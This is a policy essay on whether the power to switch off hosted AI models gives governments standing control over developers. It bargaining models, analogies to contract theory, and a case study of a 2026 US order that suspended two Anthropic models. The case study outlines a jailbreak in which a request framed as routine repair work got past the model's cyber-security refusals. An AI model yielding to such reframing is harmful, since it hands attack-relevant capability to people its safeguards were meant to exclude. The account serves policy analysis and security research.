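# Does the Power to Pause an AI Model Amount to Control Over It?

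## What it takes to switch off an AI model, and what else control involves

Switching off an AI model means making it stop producing answers or actions, or cutting off the people and programs that use it. A handful of companies can do this to the most capable commercial models, because they own or rent the computers the models run on. Governments have begun to act through these companies. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw two of them from all customers. Some people saw the order as a way to stop a model in an emergency, while others saw it as a government taking charge of a product it had not built. To judge between these views, it helps to know what can be switched off and who can do it.

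### How a hosted model runs

A developer trains a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, over months, until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Inference does not need the tight synchronisation between chips that training does, according to Tom's Hardware.

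Most users of the leading models rely on a hosted model, which runs on servers its provider controls, and never hold the weights themselves. A person types into an app, or another company's software sends a request through an API, a connection meant for programs. The provider's software checks the account, may screen the text for forbidden subjects, passes the request to one of many running copies of the model, and sends back only the answer. Several companies can be involved in handling a request. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Anthropic served Claude through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chip. Anthropic later announced that it was adding Microsoft's cloud.

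A developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download and run this open-weight model, and the developer can switch off only its own copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of ways to restrain a model already in use. All of its measures depend on the provider keeping control of the weights, and it leaves out open models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

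### Where a stop can act

Strong models run across many computers, as Axios pointed out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so turning off one server achieves little. But a hosted model can be stopped at several points between the user's keyboard and the electricity supply, and different parties have access to these points.

The provider can cut off just one account, and so can a business that has built its own product on the model, at least for its own customers. Some tools are more precise. Axios describes one from the software firm MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) or a company's whole account. The tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

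A provider can also remove one ability and leave the rest. O'Brien and colleagues list filters on the model's output, limits on its web browsing and other tools, and an end to fine-tuning, which is further training done at a customer's request. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the two models the company withdrew in June, had a restriction of this kind from its first day. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by subject, sent questions touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Restricting an ability, or slowing a model down by capping prompts per hour, requires access to the provider's serving software, which in practice usually only the provider has.

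Steps like these, short of full shutdown, are graduated measures. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would have the Department of Homeland Security consider a range of measures, from throttling a model to shutting it down. One of them is moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

When most people talk of switching a model off, they mean stopping all inference. A company can do this by stopping the model from running or by cutting off users' access to it, and the bill lists the two separately. A provider that cuts off access can still run the model for its own staff. A cloud company that resells the model can close its own channel but not the others. How much disruption a general stop causes depends mostly on how many people rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours,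 and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues warn that pulling a widely used model can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths.

The owner of a data centre can cut the power or end the lease without touching the model's software. Anthropic rents some of its computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Musk wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the formal press release. However, The Standard reported in *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* that either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, under terms disclosed in SpaceX's stock-market filing. Stopping Claude this way would be slow, and it would only be partial, since Claude also runs on Amazon's and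 Google's machines. Some researchers want to build control into the chips themselves, so that they stop working unless someone renews their permission.

The last place to intervene is the training run. Halting it delays or prevents the next model but does nothing to models already in use. The developer can order a halt, and the owner of the computers can force one. Within a company, it may be less clear who has this power, which is why Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want each laboratory to state publicly who can actually stop a training run or a release, rather than just recommend stopping or ask for a delay.

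### The means to stop and the right to order a stop

Shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a model from running or to cut off its users. Shutdown authority is the legal right to order someone who has that capability to use it. In June 2026, different parties held the two. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the Commerce Department sent a letter and Anthropic disabled access. When authority depends on another party's systems, it is limited by what those systems can do. The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, but Rozenshtein writes that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

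One subsection of the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the means to stop their models, and a separate one would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish technical control, where someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should happen.

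Legal or institutional authority to stop an AI system was missing more often than the technology in a study by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and settled some of their disagreements by hand. In 972 of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that a stop was possible in 632 of those but that something needed for it was missing, which was authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

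Perez acknowledges that the split depends heavily on one coding rule, which counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader could as easily call many of them technical. The split also reverses for systems that act on their own, where the technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases, most of them vehicles and robots. The figures are therefore a poor guide to a hosted frontier model, whose provider plainly can cut off access. They do suggest that the ability to stop a system often exists where nobody has the authority to require that it be stopped.

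Having both the ability and the right to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In the other 340 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez illustrates this with an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Riders went past him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, though every one of them could reach it and had the right to press it.

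### Five powers that go under the name of control

The escalator also shows how little else need come with a power to stop. A rider who presses the button cannot decide when the steps start moving again. Nor can the rider choose who travels on them, veto the next escalator the station buys, or redesign it. Control over an AI model divides in much the same way:

1. The power to stop the model, at any of the points described above.
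2. The restart decision: whether a stopped model may run again, and on what conditions.
3. The power to choose the model's users and the terms on which they use it.
4. Release approval: a requirement, formal or informal, to get a government's agreement before offering a model to users.
5. The power to direct training and design, and so to settle what the developer builds.

Someone who holds any of the last three on a continuing basis has standing control, meaning a lasting say over who may use a model, on what terms, or what comes after it. Public discussion tends not to separate the items on the list. For example, Digital Watch, in *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), asked in a single sentence who should use a powerful model, under what conditions, and who may switch it off.

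People disagree about control partly because they disagree about what it includes. Rosenbacke and colleagues define it as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt the action in time, with accountability for failing to do so. By that definition, someone with a working way to stop a model has most of what control requires. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, divides control into custody of the system, authority over its release, control of access and the final right to decide. It does not list the power to stop a system separately, and someone could have that power without any of the four it lists.

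The decision to restart a model deserves the closest attention, because it can be made as part of the decision to stop it without anyone noticing. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, count a moratorium on putting the model back into use until an independent review approves as a form of shutdown, although it is a rule about restarting. If a developer deletes the weights, the shutdown is final and there is no restart to decide on. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, however, a company under an order would have to preserve the weights. Someone would then have to decide when the model could run again, and the bill's text on emergency orders sets no test for that decision, though it lets the company ask for reconsideration and go to court.

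At the station, staff can restart the escalator without asking whoever pressed the button. A model's developer, however, may need the agreement of whoever ordered the stop before serving customers again. That party could agree freely or in exchange for something. When does the power to stop a model bring the other four powers with it?

### Two worries

People come to this question with opposite fears, one of which is that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous model. The sponsors of a US bill to require a kill switch say that current law does not require developers to keep a working means of intervening (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, press release from Ted Lieu's office, 2026). According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an operator can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, and this works well in many settings. But it may not be enough when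 the activity spans several systems and organisations, or when other people have already acted on what the model produced.

The other fear is that whoever can stop the model will control it. In *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Axios described an unattractive choice between trusting companies with huge commercial incentives and trusting governments that may decide in secret. It doubted that either side would accept the other having sole authority. This fear can arise even when no government is involved. When Musk claimed the right to take back SpaceX's computers, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harming humanity. A reliable switch and a clear right to order its use reduce the first fear but increase the second.

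Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC's Newsnight on 4 June 2026 that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake, and that people should want the option of braking. He meant a brake on training, which would leave today's models running. The interview followed a report in which Anthropic called for a worldwide option to slow or pause the development of frontier models, as The Journal reported in *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. In a fuller quotation that the BBC published with *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark imagined a society that pauses AI research while it goes on taking the benefits of AI in biology and medicine. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story of 23 July on the website of Ted Lieu's office, nevertheless quoted his remark in support of a bill about models already in service.

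Clark wanted the brake "so we in the world have an option". Anthropic's report specified that several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop together under rules that each could verify. Clark did not explain how to build such a brake, according to the BBC's account as republished by MyJoyOnline. Eight days after the Newsnight interview, one government ordered one company to cut off access to two models that were already running.

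## How a power to stop can become a power to set terms

An official who controls the restart can ask the developer for promises in return, such as a promise to report suspicious customers or to hold back the next model until the government has tested it. The developer has a strong reason to agree because it loses money every day the model is off. If it expects another stop whenever it breaks a promise, the official gains a continuing say in its business that no legislature voted for.

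This is the route by which a power to stop could lead to standing control. It depends on five premises:

1. A stop costs the developer a lot and the official little.
2. The developer cannot restart the model without the same official's consent.
3. No published test establishes when the official must consent.
4. The official can order another stop later.
5. No court or other reviewer acts in time to make a difference.

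### When a premise fails

A developer loses little from a stop if its customers can easily move to another of its models, so it can wait the official out. If a stop would also hurt the official, the developer has reason to doubt that the official will order one.

If a different body decides whether a stopped model can restart, or the law lets the developer restart it after fixing the fault, the official who stopped it cannot demand concessions in exchange for permission to restart. The official could still stop a model for a bad reason.

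A published test has a similar effect, because a developer that meets it can refuse anything further. US export rules on encryption worked this way for decades. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government published the key lengths that brought a product under control but kept its own assessment methods secret. AI developers have had no equivalent. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, found no published threshold behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic and no way to contest its scope. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that as of October the administration still had not released its framework for frontier models.

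If the official can stop the model only once, the leverage ends when the model restarts. A developer could agree to consult the government about every future model, switch the current one back on and then ignore the agreement, unless a court would enforce it. The threat of another stop gives the developer a continuing reason to keep the agreement.

Court review sometimes comes in time. The government had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. The digital-rights group EFF reports that a court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction before they took effect. In the case of the June shutdown, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* instead describes a private negotiation, after which Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on the nineteenth day.

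### What a developer would accept to avoid a stop

Suppose an official asks a developer to accept some condition. Let p be the chance that refusing leads to a stop, c the money the developer loses each day the model is off, and d the number of days it stays off. Refusing then costs the developer p × c × d on average. If accepting removes the threat, and the developer cares only about money, it will accept any condition that costs it less than that.

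The figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | p | c | d | Ceiling on what the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the official | 0.5 | $20 million | 18 days | $180 million |
| Firm five-day limit | 0.5 | $20 million | 5 days | $50 million |
| Firm five-day limit and a strict trigger | 0.05 | $20 million | 5 days | $5 million |
| Strict trigger only | 0.05 | $20 million | 18 days | $18 million |
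| Five-day limit that the official usually renews | 0.5 | $20 million | 20 days on average | $200 million |
| No limits, but a stop would hurt the official | 0.1 | $20 million | 18 days | $36 million |

The condition could be a delay instead of a payment. In the first row, if the developer's next model would also earn $20 million a day, the official could hold it back for almost nine days.

A strict trigger is a rule that permits a stop only in narrowly defined circumstances, so refusing an unrelated demand seldom leads to a stop. With these figures, the trigger reduces leverage more than the time limit does, and the two together remove nearly all of it.

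A time limit changes little if the official who ordered the stop can also renew it. The fifth row uses an assumed 75% chance that the official renews a five-day order each time it runs out. The model then stays off for an average of 20 days (5 ÷ 0.25), slightly longer than with no limit. If renewals succeeded only one time in five, the average would be 6.25 days and the ceiling would be $62.5 million. So how hard it is to renew an order matters more than how many days it lasts. The Atlantic Council article proposes that emergency orders lapse after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence, but the thirty-day limit alone would have changed nothing in June.

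The formula leaves out losses that continue after the restart, which would raise the ceiling. Customers who leave during a stop may never return. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the developer may not trust the official. If the developer sees a 20 percent chance of a stop even after accepting the terms, accepting lowers the risk only from 50 percent to 20, and the ceiling falls from $180 million to $108 million. The power to stop a model again at any time lets the official come back with new demands, but it also makes a promise to leave the developer alone harder to believe.

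The real values of these quantities are not public. De Mooy guesses from the laboratories' behaviour that they are "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". The laboratories may not know p themselves. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the industry could not reasonably have expected the government to use export controls as it did in June. A developer that cannot estimate the risk may well assume the worst.

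### What a stop costs the official

An official who would suffer from a stop is less likely to order one. If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the official would order a stop, the official can extract a fifth as much, as the last row of the table shows.

In June the government had its own reasons to keep the stop short. Rozenshtein noted that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could let Chinese developers win foreign markets. The Cairo Review argued that buyers who fear interference from Washington also have more reason to choose open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The think tank CEPA concluded that the "blunt kill switch" had backfired.

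These harms are real, but most of them fall on the country as a whole and take years to appear. The person who signs the order may feel little of them and may even benefit. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, whose products the Pentagon had already dropped.

Carrying out a threat once can also make the next threat more believable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded within days that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. A single order is weak evidence for that, but it gave every other developer a reason to raise its estimate of p. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that this should not become the long-term default, RANE reported.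 OpenAI may have feared a shutdown or had other reasons to cooperate.

### Residual control: the printer and the press

Economists have studied the same kind of leverage in business contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers everything. A contract lists some specific rights, and the asset's owner keeps all the others, which Grossman and Hart call residual rights of control.

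In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract does not mention one, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. In the model, the second run goes ahead whoever owns the press, because both sides gain from it and can negotiate at no cost. Ownership affects how they split the profit, because a printer who owns the press can refuse the second run and so gets a larger share.

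When no published test governs the decision to restart a model, that decision is like the missing clause in that contract, and the official who makes it is like the owner of the press. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for an official to hold such a right over a machine someone else owns, because the owner holds every right except those it has given away and those that a government or someone else has taken by force.

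They also show why a promise of restraint is hard to make binding. The owner of a firm that buys another cannot commit to intervening only when that would help, because residual rights are the ones nobody could specify in advance. An official with an open-ended power to stop models is in much the same position, since a promise to use it only in emergencies means little until someone has defined an emergency.

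The threat of a pause can affect a developer's plans long before anyone makes a demand. In the economic model, managers know how they will later divide the gains when they decide how much to invest, and those who expect a smaller share invest differently. A developer that expects to concede a lot over its most capable model has less reason to build it, or more reason to build something that officials will ignore. The threat can therefore influence what developers build next, though not necessarily in the direction officials want.

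The analogy is limited because a printer who owns the press holds every residual right over it, while an official who decides whether to restart a model holds only one right over the model. The developer still sets prices, hires researchers and chooses what to study. Hart later noted in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that it is sometimes more efficient to split these rights between several owners. A party that holds one of them can use it to bargain, but how much it can get depends on what the others hold.

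### Who writes the proposal

Who drafts the terms of a restart also matters. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed local referendums in which a body such as a school board proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The board can get a larger budget approved when the fallback is worse for voters.

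Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, the board can get $12 million approved, because the voter likes the two amounts equally. If the fallback is zero, it can get $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

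In the school board model, the law usually fixes the fallback, and the board cannot change it. An official who can shut down an AI model is in a stronger position than the board, because the official writes the proposal and also creates the fallback, which is that the AI model stays off. An official who can only approve or reject the developer's proposals is in a much weaker position, because the developer can offer just enough to get approval.

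An official who can keep coming back with new demands resembles the proposer modelled in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), who makes one proposal after another, adapting each to whatever the voters last approved. Under fairly broad conditions the proposer ends up with its favourite policy, whatever the starting point, even though the voters see what is happening. I would not rely on this result to support the premise about repeated stops, because the proposer in a legislature can win over a different majority at each step, whereas a lone developer has to agree to every step itself. The developer will refuse once the next concession would be worse for it than another shutdown. The result may be more relevant to an official who deals with several rival developers, each afraid that the others will settle first.

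### Threats that never reach a court

An official may get a concession without stopping anything. In spring 2026, before the June order, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, and the White House said no. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear whether the refusal had any legal force, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

Lawyers call this sort of pressure an agency threat. A regulator signals, in a warning letter, speech or private meeting, that it may act unless a company changes its behaviour. In 2004 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Madison River paid $15,000 and signed a settlement without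 admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had any authority in the matter. The FCC later took action against the much larger Comcast, which went to court. In 2010, five years after Madison River settled, the judges held that the agency had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service (Brito 2014, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*).

A chairman's threat can also bypass the agency's other members. An interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School about ABC's suspension of the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel includes the objection that a later FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action without a formal decision. That denied another commissioner a vote and avoided court review.

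The law professor Tim Wu argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats suit industries that are changing rapidly and where the facts are unclear. Frontier AI fits that description about as well as any industry could. Wu reasoned that an agency that writes a rule too early may be stuck with a bad one for years, while one that does nothing gives up public oversight at a critical time. Brito called this a false choice, because an agency can also open an inquiry, hold workshops or use existing emergency rulemaking procedures. He also objected that threats give regulators power without predictable procedures to constrain it.

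Wu's defence seems reasonable for a warning issued while the facts are still unclear. It weakens as they become clearer, as Wu accepts, and it never justified keeping the criteria secret afterwards. Wu also assumed that the agency could not directly enforce its threats. A company that ignored Powell's speech would have faced an investigation in which it could argue its case, whereas an official with a shutdown power may stop a company's product before the company can do so.

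### Control without ownership

Some writers on AI policy describe the wider pattern as soft nationalization, in which a government leaves the laboratories in private hands but gains a growing say over what they do. The tools include inspections, approval of large training runs, limits on customers, and seats on company boards. The Cairo Review argues that this is already happening in the United States, and that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership. It expects the government to begin with information about models, move on to conditions on training and release, and then bring the laboratories into defence and intelligence work, with outright seizure as a last resort. Several AI executives reportedly already believe that the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation before launches.

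A power to stop can become a power to set terms without a plan. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Leicht observed in *Locked Down* that officials often partly reverse such moves, but "something usually sticks". Anthropic got Fable 5 back and accepted terms that also covered future models.

However, shutdown power is only one way a government can gain this kind of influence. In 2023, years before anyone switched off a frontier model, the Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. Governments can also gain influence by awarding contracts and by helping developers get chips, power and permits.

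Companies may have their own reasons to accept the government's terms. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* applies an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, that a state can use its control over access to a crucial point in a network to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The article argues that leading AI firms stand to gain from a voluntary scheme of this kind, because it would label them trusted partners and keep smaller competitors out. Accepting the terms therefore does not by itself show that a developer feared being shut down.

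### The case against

On one view, the power to stop a model is not control over it, because an official can use it to block a product but not to run the company or make anyone build anything. The official can keep a model switched off for a year and still not get a safer one, or one that suits the army. The developer controls the researchers, computers and judgement needed to train a model, and it can also decline to release its best work or put its money elsewhere.

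This is right about the limits of a veto, but an official who holds one can still bargain for positive acts. A developer that would give up $180 million to avoid a stop might agree to build a $30 million monitoring system. The official can mostly obtain things that they can check, such as a report, a list of customers or a delayed launch. It is much harder to verify whether researchers put their best effort into a project. For the same reason, Grossman and Hart assume that no contract can specify a manager's effort. So the power to stop should give an official more say over access and timing than over research.

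Another difficulty is that small demands don't justify a shutdown. If the government values a quarterly report at $1 million, and a shutdown would cost it $50 million in disruption and embarrassment, nobody would believe a threat to switch off a major model over the report. The threat should therefore be useful only for large demands, which are also the most likely to attract attention from Congress and the press.

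I find this the most persuasive of the objections while the model is still running. But once the model is off, the official has already faced most of the consequences of stopping it, and the developer is losing $20 million a day. If refusing the report would prolong the talks by three days, refusal would cost the developer $60 million. The official can therefore attach small conditions to a restart much more easily than obtain them by threatening a stop. Graduated measures also make small threats more believable, since slowing a model for an afternoon has much milder consequences for the official than removing it. These measures are gentler in an emergency, but they could be more useful than a full stop for everyday pressure.

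The broadest objection is that some public veto over dangerous products is ordinary regulation, and that a regulator is doing its job if a developer changes its plans because the regulator could stop an unsafe model. For decades, governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, and De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. Transformer, which called the June order arbitrary, also wrote that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Rozenshtein noted that days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. CEPA adds that a voluntary scheme may not work without some form of coercion to back it.

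Even so, the five premises matter, because ordinary regulation makes several of them false. In the usual division of labour, as War on the Rocks describes it, Congress writes the authority, an agency decides cases within it and the courts review the result. A regulator in that position can insist that a developer fix a dangerous fault, but has much less room to ask for anything unrelated. In May 2026, the James Madison Institute warned against unrelated demands of this kind, which it called "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". A signed agreement may not show whether a developer accepted a condition because its model is dangerous or because it could not withstand another week offline, and without a published test, outsiders have little basis for telling which.

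## The US shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block those skills. Both were offline by Friday night. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions in two steps, on 26 and 30 June, after mostly private talks.

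### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told officials about the coming launch several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that officials had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing.

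Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in some code but complied with a request presented as ordinary repair work. Anthropic shared the research paper with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Some of the code contained publicly known flaws, and the researchers had planted flaws in the rest. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts.

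Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was instead answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

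On Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. The caller gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. The deadline passed with the models still running. Anthropic received the first written order, Lutnick's letter, at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. Some later accounts mistakenly treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey a written order.

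Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national, wherever they were. Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg noted that he did not explain why these two models posed that risk (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times).

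This was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their formal agreement to impose a new licence requirement this way.

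Unable to separate foreign users from Americans, Anthropic had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

Formally, American users lost access only as a side effect. But *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed US official, that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official's account is consistent with the demand earlier that afternoon to take both models down altogether. If the official is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to get a complete shutdown.

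### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the administration's case the next day. He wrote that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Officials had also shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that they felt they had proof.

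Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, down to Claude Haiku 4.5.

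Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later more than 100, including those of people from Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom. The signatories argued that removing the models hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other models for the same work. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps both attackers and defenders. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

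The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. The other signatories were endorsing a general view of how security work is done. Moussouris reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic had chosen whom to ask.

The comparison with other models also doesn't address part of the government's worry. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a small breach might lead to a broader jailbreak that releases abilities GPT-5.5 doesn't have. Officials seem to have reasoned this way. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

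Anthropic answered that it expects small breaches and plans for them. It sets its filters to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon's technique got only requests of that kind past them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. There is little public evidence about how much further a skilled attacker could have gone, and the NSA's assessment is not public.

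### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the government asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark IAPP repeated, that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call, that they asked only for Fable 5 to come down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

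The two sides' accounts of Friday afternoon may be compatible. Anthropic clearly did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. It is harder to establish whether the company also refused to repair the model, but that may have mattered little that day. The eventual repair took more than two weeks, so the practical choice was whether to leave the model running in the meantime. Amodei thought the flaw was too small to justify a withdrawal, and officials took that as a lack of seriousness.

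They were also angry that Anthropic had expanded access to an earlier version of Mythos. In the preceding weeks the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic ended that company's access when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also tied the June order to this episode. SK Telecom, the company named in press reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

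So the jailbreak may have been the reason for the order, or only the occasion for it. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner wondered whether security was the reason at all, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. A White House official said the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon had nothing to do with the order. Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

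### Four conditions for a restart

In the first week, officials gave several conditions for restoring Anthropic's models. On the night of the order, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), a condition Anthropic could do nothing to meet. Sacks said the restriction should end once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and a US official said much the same in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). In other press accounts, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

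The fourth answer concerned Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), in which officials complain at length about Anthropic's failure to speak their language, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". This is one person's comment and may have been partly a joke, but a company whose product is off the market has to take such hints seriously.

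Anthropic sent senior staff to Washington over the weekend for technical talks, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of various agencies then approved the changes one after another.

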